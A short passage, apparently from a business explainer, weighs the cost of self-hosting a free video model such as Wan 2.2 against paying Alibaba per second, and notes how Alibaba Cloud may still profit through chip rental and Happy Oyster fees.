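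A customer who runs the free model pays for rented chips even when nobody is playing, whereas Alibaba charges by the second. At the assumed rent, the free model becomes cheaper once people play for about nine minutes of each rented hour. The customer also needs engineers to run the service and has to check the licence. Wan 2.2 makes only silent video. A studio that wants a few test scenes a week would do better to pay Alibaba. An app with thousands of users could keep its chips busy and spread the engineers' wages over many hours, so the customers who could bring Alibaba the most revenue have the strongest reason to switch.

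Alibaba might not lose all of that money. A company that runs a free model still needs chips, and it may rent them from Alibaba Cloud. Those payments count towards Wu's target, as do fees for Happy Oyster. This may be one reason Alibaba lets its map service give away a model that competes with Happy Oyster.
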